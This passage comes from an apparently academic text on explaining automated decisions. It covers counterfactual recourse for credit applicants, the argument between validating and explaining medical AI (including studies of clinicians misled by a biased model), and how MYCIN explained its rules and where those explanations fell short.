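Here x is the person's actual inputs, x′ the altered inputs, f the model and y′ the score the person needs. The first term grows as the new score moves away from y′. The second, d, measures how far the altered inputs are from the actual ones. The search program raises the weight λ until the new score is close enough to y′.

The distance needs a common scale for years, dollars and percentages. Wachter and colleagues suggest

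d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value for input k and the middle value in the data. This distance favours answers that change only a few inputs, which are easier to read.

Suppose the typical gap on the scorecard is 20 percentage points for use of limits and five years for the age of the file. Paying down the cards from 80 to 50 per cent then has a distance of 30 / 20 = 1.5, while ageing the file from three years to seven has a distance of 4 / 5 = 0.8, so the search selects the second change. The resulting counterfactual, "If your file were four years older, we would have approved you", is correct but doesn't help someone who needs the loan this year.

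Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, dealt with this by restricting the search to changes a person can make:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The list a contains the changes to each input, +1 means approval, and A(x) is the set of changes open to this person. The program searches for the easiest feasible change that takes the person across the threshold. If A(x) allows no change to the file's age, only card balances and income can change. A(x) can also exclude impossible changes, such as a fractional number of credit cards or the loss of a doctorate.

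Sometimes no feasible change would reverse a refusal. For linear models, which include scorecards, the program can prove this, and in Ustun and colleagues' experiments it took less than a tenth of a second. The lender then knows that nothing this person can do will get them approved while it keeps the model.

Such proofs let a lender check a model before using it. Ustun and colleagues fitted a series of models to data on 30,000 credit-card customers. The models made almost the same number of errors, but only some of them left every refused customer a way to get approved. Much of the difference came from an input that recorded whether the customer had *ever* defaulted on a loan, because a customer who has defaulted cannot change that. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording whether the customer has defaulted *recently* instead.

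In another test they left people under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult then had to move at least 66 percentiles on some input to be approved, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages. No one could have found either problem from a single refusal letter.

### Reasons that offer no usable action

In *Did You Know*, VantageScore, the company behind one widely used credit score, calls reason codes "very much a road map" for people with low scores. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested how often a list of reasons shows people a way to get approved. They define an input's responsiveness as the share of possible changes to that input alone that would lead to approval. On the scorecard above, the applicant could move to three other bands for use of limits, two of which would lead to approval, so its responsiveness is 2/3. For income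 and the age of the file, it is zero. Ranking inputs by points lost therefore gives the applicant three reasons, but only use of limits could lead to approval if changed alone.

Cheon and colleagues fitted their own models to three public lending data sets and gave each refused applicant four reasons. They chose the reasons with SHAP and LIME, two feature attribution methods that they describe as widely used in lending. SHAP assigns each input a share of the model's output. On a scorecard that only adds points, that share is the applicant's points for the input minus the average points for it, much like one of the methods in the CFPB commentary.

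A standard statistical model (logistic regression) refused 56.1 per cent of the people in a data set of home-equity borrowers. Of those refused, 41.0 per cent could have won approval by changing one input, 36.8 per cent only by changing several at once, and 22.2 per cent not at all. SHAP's list contained no responsive input for 77.3 per cent of those refused, and LIME's contained none for 92.7 per cent.

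These figures make SHAP look worse than it is. No single change could have helped 59 per cent of the refused borrowers, so even a perfect list would have been useless to them. SHAP found a usable input for a little over half of the rest. On another set of about 120,000 borrowers, SHAP's list was useless to 46.8 per cent of those refused, compared with 77.3 per cent in the home-equity data. Removing inputs that nobody can change lowered the home-equity figure only to 70.3 per cent.

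A list can also include a responsive input without showing how far or in which direction to change it. In a more flexible model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99 per cent of their available credit and would have been approved at 66 per cent but not at 55 per cent. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least 581. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, that lower income is better. Lenders can prevent such results by fitting the model so that more income or less debt never lowers the score. The invented scorecard already works like this, but the applicant would still need to know that $2,000 is too little.

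Cheon and colleagues propose listing only responsive inputs and notifying developers or regulators when a person has no route to approval. This would make the letters more useful but weaker as justification. Barocas and colleagues warn that pointing people to whatever is easiest to change can hide a decision that depended mostly on something they cannot change, such as race.

Wachter and colleagues fitted a small neural network to data on law students. The counterfactuals that raised Black students' predicted grades to the average changed the students' race to white. This is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race made no difference, since it describes only one way to change the result.

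The applicant with the card debt therefore needs both kinds of statement. Advice to pay off $3,000 would not show them that a short credit file lowered their score by 50 points, which they might consider unfair to young people and recent immigrants. A list of reasons would include the short file but not the $3,000 figure.

### What the lender does not know about the applicant

A person can change an input only by taking some action, and that action may change other inputs too. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that scores both income and time in the current job. An applicant told to earn more might move to a better-paid job, which resets their time in the job to zero and may leave them worse off. If they wait for a raise instead, both inputs improve, and they may need a smaller raise than the explanation stated. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that someone who follows one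 of their own lists of changes exactly can still fail because they unknowingly changed something the list did not mention.

The choice of scale is also a problem. A year in a job might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for that person. Paying off $3,000 is much harder for someone supporting a sick parent than for someone with savings. Some applicants would do better to pay off $500, which earns 20 points, and take on extra work worth another 10. A borrower may also care more about the interest rate than about approval, and the lender decides which rate the explanation aims for. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender could choose the most profitable one.

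To give better advice, a lender needs to know more about the applicant's life. But collecting details of people's health, families and plans intrudes on the independence that the advice was meant to support. Barocas and colleagues compare this with hiring a lawyer, who also learns private facts but, unlike a lender, has a duty to act for the client.

Researchers have tried to let the applicant supply the missing facts. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds hard and soft personal limits to the search, on the grounds that universal rules, such as never advising people to become younger, do not ensure that advice is feasible for a particular person. Others give the applicant several routes to choose from, or a tool for trying out changes. These approaches remove some of the guesswork, but Barocas and colleagues note that they eventually reveal the model. With a four-input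 scorecard, a patient applicant could work out the whole points table in an afternoon, at which point offering recourse differs little from opening the model.

A less revealing option is to tell people what every successful route has in common. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient from necessary reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one type of sufficient reason. For this applicant, paying off $3,000 is sufficient, but paying off some card debt is necessary unless they wait years for the file to age. Telling them what is necessary leaves them more freedom to plan, though meeting that requirement does not guarantee approval.

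### When the route closes

Paying off $3,000 may take a year, and by then the lender may have a new model. In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) collected 27 methods for computing recourse and tested whether advice from some of them still worked after the model changed. They computed the advice from a model fitted to a German credit data set, then checked it against a model fitted to a second version of the data. With neural networks, the share of recommendations that remained valid ranged from 34 to 100 per cent across seven methods.

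LARR, the method that scored 100 per cent, found no valid recommendation for a neural network fitted to records of criminal defendants. The second German data set is a corrected edition of the first, so the test only loosely simulates the passage of time.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that no method is best. Methods designed to withstand changes in the model often require a person to change more. On a credit data set with 20 inputs, two of these methods changed all 20, while some other methods changed only one. Some of the 20 changes may be tiny, but few people could act on a letter that listed them all.

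Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues for dealing with retraining, which is that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who makes the recommended change would then get the loan even if the model has since changed. This would protect people who spend a year following the lender's advice, but it would also oblige the lender to make loans it now considers bad, for example after a recession has begun. Giving the promise an expiry date would divide that risk between the applicant and the lender.

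Even a promise would not cover everything that can change. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) object that earlier methods treat the person as fixed. A second application leads to a new decision about someone whose hidden circumstances may have changed. For example, the applicant may have paid off their credit cards but lost their job. Plečko and colleagues develop ways to estimate the effects of recourse from records of the same people before and after they acted.

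The cut-off can also move when people compete for a limited resource, a problem Jabbari (2026) examines in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*. If a lender can fund only 1,000 loans and 300 refused applicants return with 290 points, it has to turn someone away, even though the scorecard has not changed. Jabbari proposes choosing whom to advise and setting score targets that allow for a rise in the cut-off. In experiments, personal targets could make the advice hold more often, but people had to do more to follow it.

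### A better score without a better risk

An applicant can raise a score without becoming more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an action's effect on the model's inputs from its effect on the outcome the lender wants to predict. For example, opening dummy card accounts may improve the inputs without making repayment more likely.

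The applicant in the example could pay off $3,000 of card debt from earnings, which reduces their total debt, or with a loan from a relative, which leaves it unchanged. They gain 40 points on the scorecard either way. If many people borrow from relatives to pay off their cards, low card balances become a weaker sign of reliability, and a refitted scorecard will give fewer points for low balances. If it gives 20 points instead of 40, the applicant who followed the lender's advice will return with 270 points and be refused again.

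*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) examines this feedback in three methods. Ordinary counterfactual explanations often failed after people acted on them and the lender refitted the model, because they targeted inputs that do not cause the outcome. Causal recourse, which accounts for the effects of inputs on one another but still aims only to change the model's decision, also often failed. The third method looks for changes that improve the outcome itself.

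Avasarala and colleagues instead design the model and the advice together. Their procedure repeatedly refits the model to people's expected responses until the model stops changing. On credit data, the resulting models gave people less incentive to manipulate inputs that do not affect repayment. The mathematical guarantee covers models that add up weighted inputs, and holds only if people do not respond too strongly to the advice. The lender also has to know which inputs affect repayment and by how much, which ordinary loan records do not establish.

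So the case for recourse is strongest when the advice would help the borrower even without the loan. Reducing expensive card debt probably would, but opening another account to improve the mix of credit probably would not.

### How far recourse suits medicine

Wachter and colleagues also applied their method to a model that predicts diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage from eight inputs, including age, number of pregnancies and body mass index. The result for one woman was that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level in a two-hour test had been 154.3. This describes the model correctly but is doubtful as medical advice, because the insulin reading is partly a sign of how her body handles sugar, and changing it would not necessarily change the disease.

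A loan applicant wants approval, but a patient wants to be well and gains nothing from a lower risk score if the risk remains. For example, if a sepsis alert uses body temperature, a fever-reducing drug could lower the score while the infection continued. Patients also cannot reduce inputs such as their age or number of past pregnancies, and a counterfactual for a scan only shows a slightly different body.

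Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out, arguing that accurate causal models are very hard to build and that people can use counterfactuals without them. But they accept that medical professionals choosing a treatment might need a causal model. A search over the AI model's inputs cannot show which change would reduce a patient's risk, so a doctor has to look to clinical trials and other evidence about causes.

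Counterfactuals are more useful to patients for checking data. A patient who learns that one insulin reading decided the result, and knows they did not follow the instructions for that test, has good grounds to ask for another. Wachter and colleagues give this as a reason to treat inputs as independent, since errors in the data often are. A counterfactual would also supply one item on Ploug and Holm's list for contestable diagnostics, a statement of what would lead the hospital to reconsider.

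Administrative decisions in health care are closer to lending decisions. An insurer may refuse to pay for a knee operation until the patient has completed a course of physiotherapy. The patient can meet that condition, and the insurer can state it exactly. A statement of recourse does not address whether the condition makes medical sense.

### What an open learner model would add

A child using CALMsystem can see a standing estimate of their knowledge and question the evidence behind it, while a refused borrower gets only a short list of factors. An applicant who reads "Use of credit limits, age of credit file, income" does not learn that they scored 250 against a cut-off of 280, or that they came closer than someone who scored 120. US lenders must sometimes also disclose a credit score they used, but without the lender's cut-off the applicant still cannot tell how close they came.

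The list also leaves out the evidence, such as which company reported the $8,000 card balance used in the scorecard, and when. If the applicant had already paid off $4,000 by then, they need a correction rather than advice to pay off $3,000. Methods for computing recourse take the inputs as true and search for changes from there, whereas a negotiated learner model lets the person dispute the starting point.

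The reasons also leave out uncertainty. Suppose that 8 in 100 borrowers with 250 points fail to repay, against 6 in 100 with 280. The lender may have sound business grounds for drawing a line between them, but 92 of every 100 people it refuses at 250 would have repaid. An applicant who sees only the reasons could easily conclude that the lender had found them unreliable. They would also not learn that a three-year-old file gives the lender less evidence than a longer one.

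Recourse would give students advice on reaching the next level, while most skill bars show only their current one. Tutors can give such advice more safely than lenders can, because students usually raise their scores by learning the material, so score and skill tend to rise together.

A lender could move towards an open model without publishing its points table. Along with the reasons and the recommended change, it could show the applicant's score, the cut-off, and the balance it used, with its source and date.

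## The case for relying on tested performance

A doctor who receives a sepsis alert needs to know how often such alerts are right. Supporters of the third position want hospitals to test this before anyone asks how the software works.

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable. They found no consensus and no trend towards one. They name two philosophers as figureheads. Alex John London puts accuracy first, while Luciano Floridi would make explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

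### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London's argument starts from how little medicine knows about causes. Engineers understand loads and materials well enough to explain why a bridge will stand, but doctors are often less able to explain why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to prescribe both drugs because patients improved.

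Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though most of them presumably had a respectable theory behind them.

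Doctors cannot always explain their own judgement either, and an equally qualified doctor might choose differently. Researchers can at least run a program on thousands of cases with known answers and measure how often it is wrong.

If the more accurate model is opaque, rejecting it means that more patients are misdiagnosed. Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people, of whom 500 have a disease. A simple model detects 85 per cent of them and a neural network 90 per cent, with equal numbers of false alarms. The simple model therefore misses 75 people, 25 more than the network. Anyone who prefers the simple model has to show that being able to understand it prevents enough harm to make up for those 25 additional missed cases.

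### What a hospital would test

London would limit each AI tool to the tasks at which it has proved accurate, much as drug regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions. Developers would test the tool on data from varied settings and look for circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. Researchers would then compare it with current care in a trial that measures outcomes that matter to patients. The hospital would then keep auditing it, since patients and practices change. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also called for validation instead of explanations of individual outputs. They stressed testing each tool on as many different populations as possible and showing that it does not disproportionately harm marginalised groups.

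A pneumonia model shows why the exact task matters. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other people. This was true in the records because hospitals typically sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have sent away people who needed that care. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma.

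London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which is what its data could show. Nobody had validated it for the separate task of predicting who would be in danger *without* that care.

That is right about the prediction, but a hospital would still need a way to notice the mismatch. More records from similar hospitals would only have confirmed the network's accuracy, because asthma patients there would have received intensive care too. A trial in which the network decided admissions could have exposed the problem, but only by putting patients at risk. A lung specialist who read "asthma lowers risk" would probably have spotted the problem at once. So it is worth having specialists inspect a model before a trial, even if the clinicians who later use it never see an explanation.

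### Explanations added afterwards

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues criticize explanations that a second program supplies for a black box, a model too complex for people to follow. As with LIME, the black box makes the diagnosis, and a simpler model fitted to its predictions supplies the reasons that the doctor sees. Babic and colleagues do not object to interpretable models, such as a short decision tree, where the explanation and the prediction come from the same formula.

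The simpler model cannot match the black box perfectly; if it could, the black box would be unnecessary. The reasons drawn from it may therefore differ from what produced the diagnosis, and doctors may wrongly believe they understand the system better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels in a scan may also produce a quite different explanation. After a mistake, investigators who rely on such explanations could look for the cause in the wrong place.

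Babic and colleagues think regulators who insist on explanations would also rule out some of the most accurate models, particularly for scans and genetic data. They compare medical AI with prescription drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it and that other experts keep scrutinising it.

This comparison assumes that somebody has done the trials. Babic and colleagues themselves report that the FDA had cleared most AI-based devices because they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, usually without requiring a clinical trial. Published research has similar gaps. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Only 86 compared people working with and without it, and of the 26 studies that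 dealt with treatment decisions, four measured what happened to patients. Doctors who are asked to trust a tool because of its tested performance should first check that it has been tested.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. If a program estimates kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy, because patients competing for a machine are owed a fair procedure. They also suggest letting people change the inputs and see how the output changes. For example, a doctor and the prospective parents of an extremely premature baby can use a decision aid together to see how different uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. This gives people some insight into a model without showing them its internal workings, and it resembles the tools some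 researchers propose to let borrowers try out changes.

### Replies to the argument

Some critics deny that there is much accuracy to lose. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that complex models often owe their high scores to quirks of the benchmark data and that interpretable models may hold up better elsewhere. Blackman and Veerapen answer with a point from mathematics. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so

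best accuracy among explainable models ≤ best accuracy among all models

This is true, but the two sides can be equal, in which case explainability doesn't reduce performance. The claim is also about the best models that could exist, whereas a hospital chooses among the few that developers have built. The hospital can learn whether the available black box beats the interpretable model only by testing them.

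A second reply is that trial results carry over less well for AI than for drugs. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but it could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen respond that an explanation would not have made the model work in bad light. They are right, and the example supports testing at each site. But that makes validation more expensive than the comparison with drugs suggests, since a small hospital cannot simply rely on a trial from a large one.

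Others object to the comparison with lithium because a doctor who prescribes it knows which facts about the patient led to the decision, and can withhold it if the patient is much older than the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can do the same with a black box by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. This works only if the developer describes those data in enough detail. Even then, the two cases differ because every patient on lithium gets the same substance, while a diagnostic program produces a new diagnosis for each patient, and a trial shows only how often such diagnoses are correct.

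Critics also point out that an accurate tool may not improve care, because clinicians may ignore it, misread it or follow it too readily. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language-model chatbot outperformed physicians on a diagnostic reasoning task, yet physicians who could consult it did no better than those who could not. A less accurate tool that doctors understand might therefore help patients more than a more accurate one they do not. Supporters of validation can accept this if trials test the clinician and the tool together, as Babic and colleagues recommend.

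Finally, some argue that doctors cannot take responsibility for advice they cannot question. Blackman and Veerapen respond by comparing a black box to clinical practice guidelines. About half of the recommendations in guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors still weigh them against everything else they know about the patient. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that explanations are unnecessary when a clinician makes the final decision, though they find the case against black boxes that decide alone compelling. That conclusion depends on clinicians catching the tool's mistakes, and the two also cite evidence that clinicians often fail to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. They present this evidence as a problem for people who put their hopes in explanations, but it is equally a problem for their own view.

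### When the model is wrong

A randomised study run from April 2022 to January 2023 tested whether explanations help clinicians resist bad advice. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

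Each clinician first judged two cases alone, then six with predictions from an AI model. For three of the six, the predictions came from a systematically biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations as well, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

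| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations reduced the damage by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may have had no effect, made matters slightly worse, or repaired more than half of the loss. With the standard model, explanations were associated with a further gain of 1.5 points, and the two intervals overlap heavily.

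Among clinicians who saw only predictions, accuracy was 14.2 points higher with the standard model than with the biased one. That difference is several times the estimated benefit of adding explanations to either model. A hospital with a limited budget would do better to spend it on finding the bias first. The figures suggest that clinicians are not a sufficient safeguard, since those who saw the biased model's advice did worse than they had done alone.

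### Mixed results across many studies

Reviews of the wider research suggest that explanations sometimes help and sometimes do harm. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen measured whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This count does not account for the size of each study or effect. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers wrote or controlled the "AI" advice themselves.

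Strong and colleagues report more favourable results. Of 53 studies that addressed explanations or ways of showing uncertainty, 38 reported that these made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy. But 22 found that the format mattered and that some formats added mental effort or made people rely too much on the AI. Some studies evidently reported both benefits and problems.

Explanations can also add little once clinicians have the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the prediction, and 88.5 per cent when the researchers added saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.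 The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they covered (15.7 per cent), including this one, to have a low risk of bias.

The effect of explanations depends mostly on whether the AI's advice is correct. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations led clinicians to accept correct advice more often, and performance improved. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered clinicians' trust in the AI in two studies but made clinicians more likely to follow the advice in three others.

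A simple calculation shows how one explanation could produce opposite results in two hospitals. Take a yes-or-no decision in which the tool is right in a share p of cases. Suppose an explanation raises the share of right advice that clinicians follow by a, and the share of wrong advice that they follow by b. Then

change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 5 percentage points when the tool is right and lowers it by 20 when the tool is wrong. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 points if the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, but falls by 2.5 points if it is right 70 per cent of the time. Even with the more accurate tool, patients who get wrong advice are worse off than they would have been without the explanation.

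Researchers who test only correct advice can measure a but not b. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but the advice was correct in every case, which the paper lists as a limitation. The result shows that explanations can persuade clinicians to take good advice, but they might be just as persuasive when the advice is bad.

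Other differences between the studies suggest when explanations help. Explanations of the particular case worked better than general descriptions of the model. In one study, when the AI was uncertain, experts benefited from explanations and less experienced clinicians did not. But in another, the experts who found explanations useful performed worse. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) argues that explanations work best in fairly simple tasks, with accurate AI, when they draw attention to evidence that matters for the decision. When people are hurried or overloaded, an explanation can fix their attention on the AI's account of the problem, so that they look for evidence that fits it. Having people reach their own judgement before they see the AI's advice can reduce this over-reliance, and it requires no explanation.

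### The clinician and the teacher

A clinician reading a risk score has much the same role as a teacher reading a student's learner model. Both are professionals who stand between the system and the person it describes, and both are supposed to notice when the system is wrong. For this reason, EI-OSM, which collects evidence from students, teachers and parents, gives the teacher the final say.

Teachers usually have more time than clinicians, who may have only minutes. They can look through a class's learner models after a lesson and again the following week. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) concludes that some health workers need substantial time to understand a model well enough to trust it. An explanation that helps in an unhurried experiment may get only a glance on a busy ward, or may only reassure the clinician.

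A teacher can also check a doubtful estimate more easily than a doctor can. A medical test may be painful, expensive or slow, and the illness may get worse in the meantime. Sometimes nobody ever learns the correct diagnosis.

Clinicians can examine the patient, a source of evidence that many experiments leave out. The same 2023 paper points out that its invented cases could not reproduce what a clinician sees in an examination, such as changes in the skin or an unusual response. A nurse who sees that a "low risk" patient is grey and confused has strong grounds to ignore the score. Studies based on written cases may therefore underestimate how often clinicians would catch a serious mistake. A radiologist who sees only the scan has much less evidence to work with. Likewise, a teacher who has watched a student solve equations at the board can judge a skill bar better than a school manager who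 sees only the bar.

Experience with a tool may not expose its mistakes. Trust in automated systems tends to fall quickly after errors, as *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) notes, but people first have to recognise the errors. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would recognise them. In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as hardly sensitive. The labels were worthless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. After each decision, the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered.

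The doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50. They rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5.

With those treatment rates, one would expect about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients to recover, but only about 14 of the 30 others. This could mislead doctors because it makes the labels look correct, although the difference comes entirely from how often they chose to treat each group. To discover the mistake, a doctor would have to compare treated patients across the two groups. In a second experiment, the drug did nothing for anyone, and the doctors failed to realise that either. Vinas and colleagues did not test explanations, so their results cannot show whether one would have helped.

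Teachers could make the same mistake. If they give harder exercises only to students the system rates highly, those students may learn more and seem to confirm the rating. Hospitals and schools therefore need someone to make the right comparisons across many cases, because users' impressions are a poor way to monitor the system.

Some clinicians already rely on AI only when a later check will follow. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried a model on invented patient records. The model used questionnaire answers to predict which of four treatments a person needed. The psychologists were willing to rely on it for low-risk work such as screening people before a clinical interview, as long as there were safeguards such as a warning about suicide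 risk.

The psychologists whom Kelly and colleagues interviewed valued explanations that listed the evidence for and against a prediction, and charts that showed how uncertain it was. They also wanted continuing data on how well the model performed, which served a different need. The interviews covered what made clinicians trust the model, so they cannot show whether that trust led to better decisions.

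### Where tested performance is not enough

The argument for relying on performance is weaker in lending than in medicine. Babic and colleagues limit their case mainly to health care, and say that complex models may have little advantage when the data are well structured and each input has a clear meaning. Credit data are largely like that, so a lender may give up little accuracy by using a model it can explain. Lenders also have trouble measuring how often they wrongly refuse people, because they find out whether the people they approved repaid, but usually not whether the people they refused would have.

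A doctor can't learn from a program's trial results, however good, whether one patient's record contains an error. Suppose a program recommends doses of a drug that the kidneys clear from the body, and in trials its recommendation was right for 95 patients in 100. The laboratory then files one patient's kidney result under another patient's name. The program works exactly as it did in the trials and recommends a dangerous dose for the second patient. If the trial records contained similar mix-ups, the 95 per cent figure already takes them into account, but the doctor still can't tell from it that the recommendation is wrong for this patient.

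Testing the program further would not correct the record. The doctor is more likely to catch the mistake if the screen shows the kidney result that the program used, with its date and source, next to the recommended dose. Some patients could catch it too. The hospital can show that result without explaining how the program calculates a dose, so people who are happy to rely on a black box have no reason to object.

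## Whether what is shown is what the system used

A hospital can show a kidney result beside a recommended dose because the program reads that result from a labelled field. Showing how the program got from the result to the dose can be much harder. Designers of open learner models seldom have this problem, because their systems already store a list of named skills with a number for each, and the designer only has to display it. A credit scorecard is similar, since its points table is both the model and a readable account of it.

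Conati and colleagues took design questions from Bull and Kay, including how closely the display should match the underlying model. Skill bars match it very closely. The pie charts in TARDIS, the job-interview trainer, match it less closely because they summarise what a machine-learned model inferred from gaze, gesture and voice. Trainees can also see the raw signals on a timeline, but not the calculation that turned them into a judgement.

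The main problem with early medical systems was that their explanations could match the computation exactly and still give no reason to accept the result. Explanations of machine-learned models more often offer a sensible reason that may have had little to do with the output.

### How MYCIN replayed its rules

MYCIN was a knowledge-based system that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It held several hundred if-then rules written with specialists and worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could establish the organism's identity, then checked their conditions and prompted the doctor for any facts it needed.

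A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY at any question. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which the question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

1. The first WHY brings up Rule 037. The program has already established that the organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and "facultative", meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also caught it outside hospital, there is strong evidence, 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1, that it belongs to a family called Enterobacteriaceae.
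2. A second WHY goes up one level. The family matters because Rule 003 uses it to identify the organism.
3. The doctor then types HOW to ask about the oxygen finding. It came from Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic.
4. HOW for the staining result produces "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN could answer questions about its reasoning because it recorded each consultation as a tree. Each branching point held a goal, the rules the program had tried and, where a rule had failed, the condition that stopped it. The WHY command moved up the tree, and the HOW command moved down it. When a doctor asked why MYCIN had *not* reached some conclusion, it found the rules that would have led there and reported what had blocked them, similar to later counterfactual explanations.

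The programmers had also built every rule from about 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so MYCIN translated the same rule it ran. Nobody had to write a separate explanation that might later not match the program. The explanations' fidelity was close to perfect, although a doctor might need to ask several questions to get a complete one. MYCIN multiplied a rule's certainty by that of its least certain condition. If the doctor was sure of everything else, the evidence from Rule 037 came to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while the rule on the screen showed 0.8.

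### What the rules left out

William Clancey built GUIDON, a tutor that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He was testing whether the rules were good teaching material, as they should be if they contained what specialists knew. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he reports that the explanations could do little to help a student.

One of the rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. A student who asked why could get only the rule. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule, for example when the infection might kill the child and stained teeth are the smaller harm.

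The rules also obscured the strategy behind MYCIN's questions. A rule about alcoholism required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The order of these conditions makes no logical difference, but the rule's author put age first, which stopped MYCIN from asking whether a small child drank. Elsewhere, the order of questions had no diagnostic meaning. MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule number 543, and rules were numbered in the order people entered them. A student who tried to learn diagnosis from the sequence of questions would have been misled by such cases.

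The certainty numbers in MYCIN's rules were also ambiguous. Clancey found that the number attached to a causal rule generally reflected both how probable the diagnosis was and how serious it would be to overlook it. In the steroids rule, *E. coli* gets 0.4. MYCIN displayed this stored number correctly, but a patient who saw it would probably take it for a 40 per cent chance, when part of it may reflect the danger of leaving *E. coli* untreated.

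Clancey could not get the missing reasons just by asking specialists, because physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave slow and tentative answers. Some had learned through false explanations. For example, medical students used the explanation that "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low sugar in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited that explanation, but low sugar is still a useful sign.

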